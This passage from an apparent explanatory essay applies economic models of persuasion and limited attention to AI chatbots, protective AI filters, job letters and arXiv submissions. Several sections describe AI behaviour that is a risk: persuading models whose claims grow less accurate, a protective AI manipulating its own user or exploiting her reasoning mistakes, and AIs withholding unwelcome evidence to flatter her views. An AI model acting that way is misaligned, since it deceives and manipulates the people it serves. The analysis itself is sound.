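Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. The comparison with the chatbot depends heavily on their assumption that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the experts' median answer of 14%, video advertising would cost only about $7 per voter. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived as well, the chatbot would cost at least $340 per voter.

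Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Fewer than 1% of people who saw the paid Meta advertisement exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, which may be an upper limit.

Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On the college fees question, four of the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If lasting effects grew proportionally, the chatbot's cost per voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. Free computing would hardly change that cost, because computing made up only about 1% of the cost of a conversation on Meta.

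### Poorer campaigners and the suppliers of AI

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They say it could also concentrate power, because the best systems might go to those who already have the most resources. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the systems could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The researchers did not test any of these possibilities.

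The argument that AI helps poorer campaigners is strongest where AI replaces paid labour. The canvassers in these experiments earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in pay. A charity that couldn't afford these canvassers can afford an AI that raises more money than they did. But the charity still has to pay to reach people, and a richer opponent can afford to reach more of them.

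The effect of AI also depends on which kinds of evidence it makes cheaper. In the table of costs and quitting points, the voter is right 89% of the time when costs fall by 90% for both parties, because both can afford to go on until the truth is fairly clear. AI may cut costs that much when producing evidence means finding and analysing existing records, but it lowers the cost of a two-year field trial of heat pumps in old houses much less.

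The argument about suppliers has some indirect support. Chen, Kalla and Le found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of participants on the minimum wage, while Grok 4 moved 10.7%. If this difference worked like a cost disadvantage of the same size between otherwise equal parties, the side with the stronger model would win about 58% of contests in the war of information. A supplier could create such a gap by giving one side a weaker model, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

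The models in that study argued for and against both policies, and a model refused its assigned side in only one recorded conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came fairly close to Claude on the minimum wage, at 14.5% and 13.6%. As long as several suppliers offer models of similar strength, a campaign that one supplier turns away can go to another. The danger is greater if one supplier is far ahead or if all of them refuse the same positions.

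One developer can also supply the models for both sides of a contest. If the heat pump company's AI and the homeowner's protective AI both run on its models, that developer decides how strong each AI is.

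## Scarce attention and floods of messages

AI makes sales pitches cheaper to write, but it doesn't give the homeowner more time to read them. In most of the models so far, she can read everything. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, instead treat attention as a common resource, like a fishery open to every boat. Each company that writes to her takes attention away from the others and pays nothing for it.

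### When sending costs almost nothing

In Anderson and de Palma's model, the receiver can't tell what is in a message before opening it, so she opens some at random. A company writes to her if its profit from a message she reads, times the chance that she reads it, covers the cost of sending. Let π(n) be that profit for the nth most profitable sender, φ the number of messages she reads and γ the cost of sending one. The number of messages sent, n, then satisfies

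(φ/n) · π(n) = γ.

Suppose the homeowner reads ten messages a day, each company can send her one, and the nth most profitable message earns its sender £100/n if she reads it. If sending a message costs £2.50, 20 companies write to her. The twentieth message would earn £5 if read and has an even chance of being read, so its sender just breaks even. Suppose also that eight of the 20 messages are useful to her, and that the useful share falls as companies with less profitable messages join in.

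| Cost of sending a message | Messages sent per day | Useful messages among them | Useful messages she reads | Senders' combined profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2.50 | 20 | 8 | 4 | £130 |
| 2.5p | 200 | 20 | 1 | £24 |
| 0.025p | 2,000 | 50 | 0.25 | £3.60 |

At the lowest cost, she reads one useful message every four days, even though more useful messages reach her than before. The senders also lose, because most of the messages she opens now come from companies that earn almost nothing from them. A charge that raised the cost from 0.025p to 2.5p would leave the 181 most profitable senders better off, even after paying it. The 1,800 companies that stopped writing would lose about 70p a day in total.

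The table assumes she keeps reading ten messages a day. In the model, she stops when reading the next message would cost her more than the average message is worth to her. If a useful message is worth £1 to her, and her time costs 4p for the first message of the day, 8p for the second and so on, she reads ten of 20 messages at the highest sending cost. At the middle cost she reads three or four of about 120, and at the lowest about one of 700. Fewer messages are sent than in the table only because she has mostly stopped reading.

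A charge can even benefit every sender. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, points out that charges shift the work of screening to the senders, who know what their messages contain. Suppose two sellers can write to two households, and each household opens one message a day, chosen at random. Each seller's product suits a different household, and the seller earns £10 when that household opens its message and £1 when the other does. If sending is free, both sellers write to both households and each earns £5.50 on average. If each message costs 60p, neither seller writes to the wrong household, because an even chance of earning £1 is worth only 50p. Each seller then earns £9.40 after the charge. Without a charge, better targeting technology might not achieve this. Hefti and Liu (2020), in *Targeted information and limited attention*, find that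 limited attention can give firms a reason to behave like mass advertisers even when they can target perfectly.

But a charge favours the senders who gain most from being read, and those senders may not be the ones who help the reader. Anderson and de Palma describe a "Gresham's law of junk mail", in which the most profitable messages are the least useful and drive out all the others. If the remaining messages aren't worth the effort of opening even one, people stop reading altogether. A heat pump company may earn as much from an unsuitable house as from a suitable one. A charity that warns people about bad installations earns nothing when they read its message, so a charge might stop the charity from sending messages before it stops the company.

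### Burying a fact on purpose

None of the senders in these examples wants the flood. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models both this accidental overload and overload that one party creates deliberately.

Messages can flood a decision maker without anyone intending it. Suppose she has time to consider two proposals in depth, and experts pay to send her short summaries of theirs. When sending is expensive, only experts with good proposals find it worthwhile, so she can pick two at random. As the cost falls, weak proposals arrive too, and she has to read the summaries to find the good ones. Eventually there are so many weak proposals that she gives up and picks at random again. If experts can pay to improve their proposals, they then stop, because she can no longer find the better ones.

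In the deliberate case, a customer already intends to buy and the seller must disclose a fact that might change her mind. The seller can comply but surround the fact with irrelevant ones. Suppose the heat pump company must disclose that its pump works poorly in very cold weather, and puts this among 199 harmless statements. A homeowner who checks two of the 200 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A small charge on messages wouldn't prevent this, because at 0.025p each the extra statements would cost the company about 5p.

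Persson's model also predicts that a seller will flood a customer with information if she will buy unless she learns something bad. If she won't buy without more information, the seller needs her to learn something good, and so offers a simple product and a clear explanation. The seller can also complicate the product itself, for example by splitting one price into a dozen fees and discounts, so that no single item she checks would change her decision. Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks in which the median disclosure document ran to 111 pages. Requiring disclosure alone does little to prevent these tactics, so Persson suggests also regulating its format and, in some cases, the design of the product.

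### When reading takes effort

Economists call a receiver rationally inattentive if she decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit against the effort. Arieli and colleagues discuss work by Wei and by Bloedel and Segal on persuading such a receiver, who may blur the evidence herself to save effort. They also describe how Lipnowski and colleagues split this receiver into two people with the same payoff, one who blurs the information and one who acts on it. A protective AI could do the blurring for the person it serves.

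A loyal filter that only removes information can help a judge who finds reading tiring, though it is useless to one who reads without effort. If an investigation grades defendants on a scale of ten, and the judge would convict anyone graded six or higher, the filter can replace each grade with "convict" or "acquit", which gives the judge less to absorb without changing any verdicts.

Effort also changes what the prosecutor has to offer. Suppose reading costs the judge κ times the average squared change in the judge's belief. The usual investigation leaves the judge no better off than acquitting everyone, so the judge won't make the effort to read it. By Arieli and colleagues' test for when a mediator passes messages on intact, the judge reads the reports in full only if a "guilty" report brings belief to a level t for which

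2t − κt² ≥ 1.

When κ is 0.75, t has to be at least 2/3. The prosecutor's best investigation then gets 45% of defendants convicted instead of 60%, and the judge is right 85% of the time instead of 70%. The effort of reading reduces the judge's payoff by about 0.08, to 0.77, which is still higher than the 0.70 for a judge who reads effortlessly. Limited attention works here like the filter's threshold in the earlier example, but nobody has to promise anything. The benefit disappears if reading takes too much effort. When κ is above 2.5, the judge reads nothing and acquits everyone.

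### Job letters after ChatGPT

Job applications show what can happen when, with AI, one kind of message takes almost no effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. The jobs date from January 2021 to July 2024, and they compared those posted before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

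A language model scored the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post and understood the task. It scored every letter from before ChatGPT and about 39% of the later ones. Questions about tailoring counted double, and letters almost entirely copied from another application by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Click records showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the post.

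| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in five-star completions with a better letter | about 5 points | none detected |

A "better letter" here is one that scores one standard deviation higher. The last two figures for the period after ChatGPT come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers could treat a tailored letter as a sign that the worker would make an effort. Letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and the ones that workers spent the least time on tended to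 score highest. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell letters apart, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the differences.

The completion figures cover only workers who got the job, of whom there were just 1,659 in the later period. To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were slightly better off because they paid lower wages. Most of the harm fell on high-ability workers, who could no longer use letters to stand out.

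Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave the AI tool to workers with certain paid memberships in April 2023. Across 5.8 million applications, the link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%. Experienced employers adjusted the most. But they found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, whereas the simulation had predicted 5% lower wages and slightly less hiring. The data cover only about five months after the launch, and the totals could hide changes in who got the jobs.

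Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores. The link between a worker's score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Homeowners who can no longer learn anything from a well-written pitch may similarly fall back on brands they know, which would give established companies an advantage even if their evidence was no better.

### A cap on scientific papers

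Submissions are also flooding arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

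On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it works out new rules and improves its moderation tools. A year earlier, it had started requiring computer science submitters to prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted their survey articles and position papers (Singh, 2025).

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose about 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, the new cap's first month. There might have been even more without the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the submitter.

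A cap also selects papers differently from a charge. Under a cap of two, someone can post two poor papers but not three good ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based its limit on how much its volunteers can handle, even though AI lets researchers get from a question to a result in days. The submission figures show that the people who check papers have become the bottleneck, but they can't settle this argument because they don't show whether the average paper has become less useful.

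### Getting people to listen

One objection to worries about AI persuasion is that most people won't talk to a persuasive chatbot. Cheaper AI can increase the number of persuaders but not the number of people with time to listen. In the advertising trial by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid advertisement got into a conversation, so even a 13-point effect on each of them would have raised average support by less than 0.13 points. When AI out-argued debaters and canvassers, the participants were paid to take part.

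This is a good reason not to multiply the effects found in experiments by the size of a population. It applies less where people already have to read what others send them. Employers on Freelancer.com, for example, received the AI's text in applications they were already reading, so they didn't have to choose to talk to an AI. It may also apply less where a protective AI handles its user's messages, because that AI doesn't get bored or hang up. A persuading AI could then get a full hearing from every household's agent, although it would still have to get something through to the human.

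### When the AI reads first

The homeowner's AI can read all 2,000 messages. If it made no mistakes, it would find the 50 useful ones, and she could spend her day's reading on ten of them. She would be better off than when only 20 companies wrote to her, because she would have more good messages to choose from. The companies with useful messages would also gain, since their chance of reaching her would rise from one in 200 to one in five.

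The AI's mistakes matter more as the number of messages grows. Suppose it passes on 90% of the useful messages and wrongly passes on 10% of the rest. With 20 messages a day, she gets about seven useful ones and one useless one, and has time to read them all. With 2,000, she gets 45 useful messages and 195 useless ones, and fewer than two of the ten she reads are useful. For seven of the ten to be useful, the AI would have to cut its error rate on useless messages to 1%.

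Anderson and de Palma find that congestion can persist among the messages that survive a first sorting, and that a small charge on sending still helps. So the homeowner's last few minutes of attention become the limit, and companies will try hard to get them.

Sellers who bury facts have more to lose, because an AI can search all 200 statements for the one about cold weather and add up the dozen fees, as long as it can recognise what matters. This could reduce the need for some of the rules on format and product design that Persson suggests.

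But an AI that reads for its user can also weaken the user's position. If it reads the prosecutor's reports and tells the judge only "convict" or "acquit", the judge no longer has to make an effort, so the prosecutor no longer has to offer evidence worth the effort. The judge's accuracy falls from 85% back to 70%. If the judge insists on reading the evidence behind each recommendation, the prosecutor must still make that evidence worth reading. A loyal AI that wanted to spare the judge effort would then have its own reasons to block or blur weak reports.

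Having an AI read messages also costs money. If reading a message costs the homeowner 0.025p, the same as it costs a company to send one, then reading 2,000 messages a day costs her about £180 a year. The senders together pay the same amount, but they split it 2,000 ways. Persson suggests that poorer people may have less attention to spare and that sellers may exploit this. If poorer people can afford only a cheap AI that skims messages, sellers could exploit that too.

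## People who misread evidence

In the models so far, receivers may lack time or make random mistakes, but they draw the right conclusion from what they read, so no persuader, however capable, can shift their average belief. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and a side with more money can exploit these to shift their average belief as well as their decisions.

### Counting one report ten times

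Suppose the homeowner thinks a heat pump is as likely to suit her house as not. She reads a report that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the pump suits her house as if it doesn't, so her belief should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The company's AI then rewrites the report in other forms, such as a news story, a forum post and a comparison table, until she has seen ten versions. All ten use the same data, so her belief should stay at 0.6. If she treats them as independent reports, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times and reaches about 58 to 1, a belief of 0.98. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

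An opponent helps less than one would hope. Suppose a boiler company circulates six versions of an equally strong report against the heat pump. The two underlying reports cancel out, so her belief should be 0.5. But she counts each version as a separate report, which gives her ten for the heat pump and six against. The four extra in favor put the odds at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a belief of 0.84.

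Only the difference between how many copies each side sends matters. If AI makes copies ten times cheaper and both companies spend as much as before, they send 100 and 60 copies, the difference grows from 4 to 40, and the odds become about 11 million to one. In the war of information, cutting both sides' costs by 90% raised the voter's accuracy from 63% to 89%. Here the same cut makes the richer side almost unbeatable, because the money pays for repetition instead of new facts.

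Copying can also move average belief. Suppose the company has one such report on each house, favourable for half of them, and publishes each favourable report ten times and each unfavourable one once. Owners end up assigning a probability of either 0.98 or 0.4 to a heat pump suiting their house. The average is 0.69, although heat pumps suit only half the houses. If the company published each favourable report only twice, the average would be 0.55.

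### Honest outlets that mislead together

In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin model a persuader that controls several outlets and chooses how their reports are correlated. The receiver knows how accurate each outlet is but treats them all as independent. With enough outlets, the persuader can bring the receiver as close as it likes to any belief it chooses for each state of the world, with probability approaching 1.

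In their example, two states are equally likely and the persuader simply wants the receiver to be wrong, with a belief of at least 2/3 in the false state. With one outlet it succeeds a third of the time. Copying one report raises this, but never to one half, because a report that points to a state has to be more common when that state is true. With ten outlets that are each right 60% of the time, the persuader can succeed in two thirds of cases by mixing the reports:

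- In one third of cases, all ten outlets report the truth.
- In the other two thirds, four report the truth and six report the opposite.

Each outlet is right 60% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4), as the receiver believes. When she sees six reports for the false state and four for the true one, she assigns a probability of 0.69 to the false state.

Checking each outlet's record would reveal nothing wrong. But anyone who knew the arrangement could always infer the truth by believing the reports when all ten match and rejecting the majority view when only six agree. A protective AI that had followed the outlets over many cases could work this out. Levy and colleagues call their result a worst case because the persuader commits to the arrangement, may need a great many outlets, and faces a receiver who suspects no coordination.

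Competition doesn't solve the problem. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin give two opposed campaigns the same number of outlets, all equally accurate. Undecided voters who read the messages correctly learn the truth, as the judge does with two lawyers. Voters with correlation neglect side with the majority of messages, and each campaign tries to undo whatever the other does. The more outlets each campaign has, the more often these voters choose wrongly, even though neither side has an advantage.

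### Mistakes that protect the receiver

Some mistakes make persuasion harder. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers whose belief after a message depends only on what the correct belief would be, such as people who react too little to evidence or give too little weight to the prior. The string method still finds the persuader's best experiment if the graph shows what such a receiver would do at each correct belief.

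The courtroom example shows how much the kind of mistake matters. In the first three rows of this table, the prosecutor knows how the judge reads evidence and designs the best investigation for that judge. In the last row, the prosecutor runs one test and presents the result as ten.

| How the judge reads evidence | Correct belief after a "guilty" report | Convicted | Verdicts that are right | Judge's average belief in guilt |
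|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Moves half as far as the evidence warrants | 0.70 | 43% | 87% | 0.30 |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76% | 54% | 0.38 |
| Takes ten copies for independent reports | 0.32 | 94% | 36% | 0.47 |

The slow-moving judge does better than the accurate one because the prosecutor has to supply stronger evidence, which is also why the filter's threshold worked. A judge who moved only two sevenths as far as the evidence warrants would always be right, because only proof would raise the judge's belief in guilt to one half. A more stubborn judge would never convict, and would be right 70% of the time. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a consumer can be better off with a bias against a product, because the firm selling it then has to limit its recommendation to cases where the product suits her well.

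A receiver with correlation neglect can end up with different beliefs depending on whether the same evidence arrives as one report or ten, so correlation neglect falls outside this family of mistakes. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a persuader always does at least as well against such a receiver as against one who reads evidence correctly, because the persuader can still send a single report.

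People may also overlook a link between two facts. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) gives the example of a company that cares only whether a new factory would be profitable and hires a consultant who cares only whether it would be sustainable. A company that understands how profit and sustainability are related makes the right decision 70% of the time. A company that thinks they are unrelated is right 75.8% of the time, because the consultant's recommendation to build has to be stronger evidence that the factory would be profitable. The mistake helps only if it makes the company underestimate how often it and the consultant want the same thing. Otherwise it can hurt the company.

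### Selling an interpretation

A persuader can also offer an explanation of the evidence without changing it. In an example from *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success never changed. An investor who assumes this, and who initially considered every probability of success equally likely, gives the next startup a 57% chance. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the estimate to 80%.

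The investor accepts whichever explanation makes the past record more likely. The record has a probability of 1.7% under the true explanation and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's false one, so the investor accepts the false one. The investor doesn't account for the entrepreneur having chosen the explanation after seeing the record.

There is a limit to what explanations can do. If an explanation makes the record unsurprising, the record is not a good reason to change one's mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the highest probability any explanation can give the evidence, while moving the receiver from prior μ₀ to belief μ, is

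1 / max [μ(ω)/μ₀(ω)],

where the maximum is over all states ω. To raise an investor's belief that a fund is good from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, a broker needs an explanation that gives the fund's past returns a probability of at most 0.4. The broker can succeed if the investor's own explanation gives them 0.35, but not if it gives them 0.45. Persuaders therefore have the most room when the record looks random, because even the true explanation then makes it unlikely.

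Suppose a second persuader wants the investor to stay away from the startup, and the investor will consider any explanation. In the only equilibrium, the investor ignores the record and returns to the prior estimate of 50%. Each persuader has to offer an explanation that fits the record better than the other's, and the best-fitting explanation is that this record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's chances. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that competition neutralizes the data. The investor is worse off than if neither persuader had spoken, because the estimate would then have been 57%. An investor who needs a 55% chance would have invested at that estimate but doesn't at 50%.

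Naive people do better when the parties compete with facts than when they compete with interpretations. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that opposed parties can lead a buyer to the right decision even if she believes whatever she is shown and never wonders what is missing. This requires that the parties know the facts and can prove them but not fake them, and that every wrong decision hurts some party that could correct it. If the heat pump company leaves out the pump's poor performance in cold weather, the boiler company mentions it. The boiler company can't correct a false interpretation as easily, because the true one may fit the evidence less well.

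### What people do with an AI's facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI persuasive, involving 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments measured opinions on the same 0-to-100 scale as the later comparison with debaters and canvassers.

Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added only about 0.4 points in total.

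The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
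| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations (open models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to about seven.

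The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, since telling one model to make up information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. A protective AI that removed every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive conversations would still leave about 16 accurate ones, all chosen by one side. If each claim is worth 0.3 points, fact-checking would remove only about 2 of the 15.9 points.

People who learn more facts should change their minds more, so these results don't show that participants misread anything. A quiz with right answers is a better test. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans. Some answered ten two-choice questions, and others tried to persuade them. Quiz takers worked alone or with a persuader, which was either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question,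 the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The best quiz takers and human persuaders won bonuses.

People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. They got 82.4% right when the AI argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

Chance decided which answer the persuader argued for, so its support for an answer was no evidence that the answer was right. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked to the AI scored about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked alone. But their average confidence was 78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for people working alone, even though Schoenegger and colleagues had warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful. They may have grown warier with practice. The AI's lead over human persuaders in getting people to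 choose its answer began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question.

AI can also influence people in ways that look more like learning. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts from competing sides. The experiment assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy or, as a control, travel with one of six models. The policy discussions covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The models were told to act as discussion partners and were given no side to argue for. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern.

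The resemblance was only partial, because the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. Another limitation is that about half the proposals were about chatbots themselves. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the idea that AI conversation inherently misleads people. It is more relevant to what a protective AI might do if its user asked it to talk an issue through than to what an AI working for a seller might do.

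### Which mistakes to correct

Copied reports are the clearest case for correction. A loyal filter with no information of its own cannot help a judge who reads everything correctly. But if the homeowner counts ten versions of one report as ten reports, a filter that deletes nine of them lowers her belief from 0.98 to 0.6. If the filter also cuts the boiler company's six versions to one, her belief returns to 0.5. The filter has to recognise when a news story and a forum post are based on the same data, which a persuading AI will try to disguise. It also has to leave independent reports alone, because ten independent reports would justify a belief of 0.98.

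Correcting a judge who updates too little on evidence is riskier. If the judge's AI taught the judge to read evidence perfectly, the prosecutor would respond with weaker evidence, and accuracy would fall from 87% to 70%. The correction is worth making when nobody designed the evidence with the judge in mind. For example, if an ordinary public study justifies a 0.6 belief in guilt, the uncorrected judge reaches only 0.45 and wrongly acquits.

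A protective AI may be able to protect its user better with a false explanation than with the true one. In the startup example, an investor who will consider any explanation can end up with an estimate of 99%, even when someone offers the true explanation alongside the entrepreneur's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that an ally who cares only about the investor's final belief can limit that estimate to 76% by offering an untrue explanation. This explanation fits the record 29 times better than the truth and would lead to the correct estimate of 57% if the investor accepted it. An AI that did this would be exploiting its user's mistake for her own good. It could instead look for evidence that is hard to reinterpret. Such evidence limits persuaders, while more ambiguous evidence gives them more freedom. For the homeowner, measuring her house's heat loss would be more useful than collecting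 another hundred testimonials.

A protective AI could exploit the same mistakes for worse reasons. It could present one objection to heat pumps as six separate warnings, or choose whichever interpretation of the field data puts her off. It would have a reason to do this if it were judged by how many sales it blocked rather than by how well it served her. She might not notice, since people in the quiz chose the answer a deceptive AI was steering them toward about 46% of the time.

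The timing of a correction probably matters too. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their beliefs after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed them a lot early on, then gradually went part of the way back. A protective AI that waits until the end of a conversation to correct the persuader may therefore be too late to prevent most of the change.

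Developers might want to test such an AI on simulated users, but Moore and colleagues found that language models told only to play the person being persuaded did not change their beliefs the way people do. One of these simulated users moved toward the position of even a naive persuader. A protective AI tuned on that simulated user could correct mistakes its real user doesn't make.

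## Polarization when each side's AI screens out the other side's evidence

A protective AI that serves its user's interests shows her evidence that she is wrong whenever that would improve her decision, but one that serves her present opinions withholds that evidence. When people on opposite sides of a question all have AIs that serve their opinions, each side may see only the evidence that supports its view.

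### Ten reports and two neighbours

Two neighbours own identical houses. One likes the idea of a heat pump and the other doesn't, but both think there is a 50% chance that a heat pump would suit their houses. There are ten independent reports on the question, each with a 70% chance of being right. Five favour the heat pump and five count against it, so anyone who read all ten would still put the chance at 50%.

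Each neighbour's AI finds all ten reports and withholds the five that its user wouldn't like. Each of the other five multiplies the odds in favour of the user's preferred view by 7/3, so together they multiply those odds by about 69. If the neighbours take the reports they see at face value, one moves from 0.5 to 0.99 and the other from 0.5 to 0.01. But if they know that there were ten reports and which kind their AI withholds, they can infer that the missing five point the other way. They then stay at 0.5, as they would if they had seen all ten.

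In practice, few users would know how many reports their AI had found. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) models this problem with friends instead of AIs. Some friends pass on only news that supports one side, and the receiver knows which friends these are. When one of them is silent, the friend either got no news or got news that supports the other side. A receiver who knows how often her friends get news interprets their silence correctly, and in the long run she learns the truth however one-sided they are. Beliefs polarize only if the news is not accurate enough and people underestimate how often their friends get it, which leads them to read too little into silence.

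The table applies this model to the neighbours. Every search by their AIs finds a report, but the neighbours may think that some searches find nothing. The last column shows how accurate reports must be for both neighbours to learn the truth after very many searches.

| Searches that the neighbours think come back empty | Beliefs after the ten reports | Accuracy needed to learn the truth eventually |
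|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | 0.50 and 0.50 | anything above 50% |
| One in ten | 0.70 and 0.30 | above 55% |
| Half | 0.95 and 0.05 | above 77% |
| They ignore missing reports altogether | 0.99 and 0.01 | 100% |

Suppose reports are right 70% of the time. Two neighbours who think one search in ten comes back empty disagree at first but eventually learn the truth. If they instead think half of searches come back empty, each becomes certain of what they wanted to believe, even though one of them is wrong.

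Bowen and colleagues suggest that news aggregators could help by combining weak reports into stronger ones. If an aggregator published only the majority view from each set of three reports, its summaries would be right 78% of the time. That accuracy would be just enough for the neighbours who think half the searches find nothing, even if their AIs withheld every unwelcome summary.

Partial screening does much less harm. In one of Bowen and colleagues' simulations, each person has 24 friends who share only one side's news, 16 who share only the other side's and 16 who share everything. People underestimate by a tenth how often their friends get news, and the beliefs of two people whose friends are imbalanced in opposite directions diverge. But the model's formula implies that this happens only if each piece of news is right less than about 51% of the time. If the news were right more than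 about 55% of the time, even people who drew no inference from a friend's silence would learn the truth from these friends.

People seem to infer too little from missing evidence. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Enke in which participants knew the exact rule that selected their information and still adjusted too little for it, even after a reminder. They show that modest errors of this kind could reproduce the split in American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. The match doesn't show that selective sharing caused the split, since other explanations would fit the same figures.

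### Why a user might keep a screening AI

An AI that is loyal to its user has no reason to withhold reports if the user reads them correctly and has time for them all. But a user who doesn't take screening into account may prefer an AI that screens. Screening leaves her at 0.99, so she thinks she will almost certainly choose the right heating system. An AI that showed her every report would leave her at 0.5 and seem less helpful.

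An AI might also screen evidence to avoid appearing to disagree with its user. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models a sender who may have a piece of evidence and chooses whether to disclose it. The sender wants the receiver to think that the two of them agree, and doesn't care what the receiver does.

Suppose a homeowner expects a heat pump to save her nothing, while her AI expects it to save £200 a year but is less sure of its estimate. When they see a study, she moves her estimate halfway to the study's result and the AI moves its own three quarters of the way. A study that found a £200 loss would bring them to the same estimate, a £100 loss. A study that found a £600 saving would bring her to £300 and the AI to £500. The AI therefore discloses results close to a £200 loss and withholds those far from it, even though it is more optimistic about heat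 pumps than she is.

The evidence disclosed tends to confirm the opinion of whichever party is more confident. Khalmetski and colleagues also find that a receiver learns more from a sender whose opinion is further from her own. Such a sender's silence already suggests wide disagreement, so the sender has less to lose by disclosing. Senders, however, prefer receivers who think as they do. Users would learn less if they were matched with AIs that share their outlook.

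### When one-sided news is useful

A rational user with little time may have a good reason to want one-sided news. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that a heat pump would suit her house, and she would buy one if the chance were at least 50%. She has time for one recommendation from one of two sources:

- The source that favours boilers recommends a heat pump for half of the suitable houses and none of the unsuitable ones.
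- The source that favours heat pumps recommends one for all of the suitable houses and half of the unsuitable ones.

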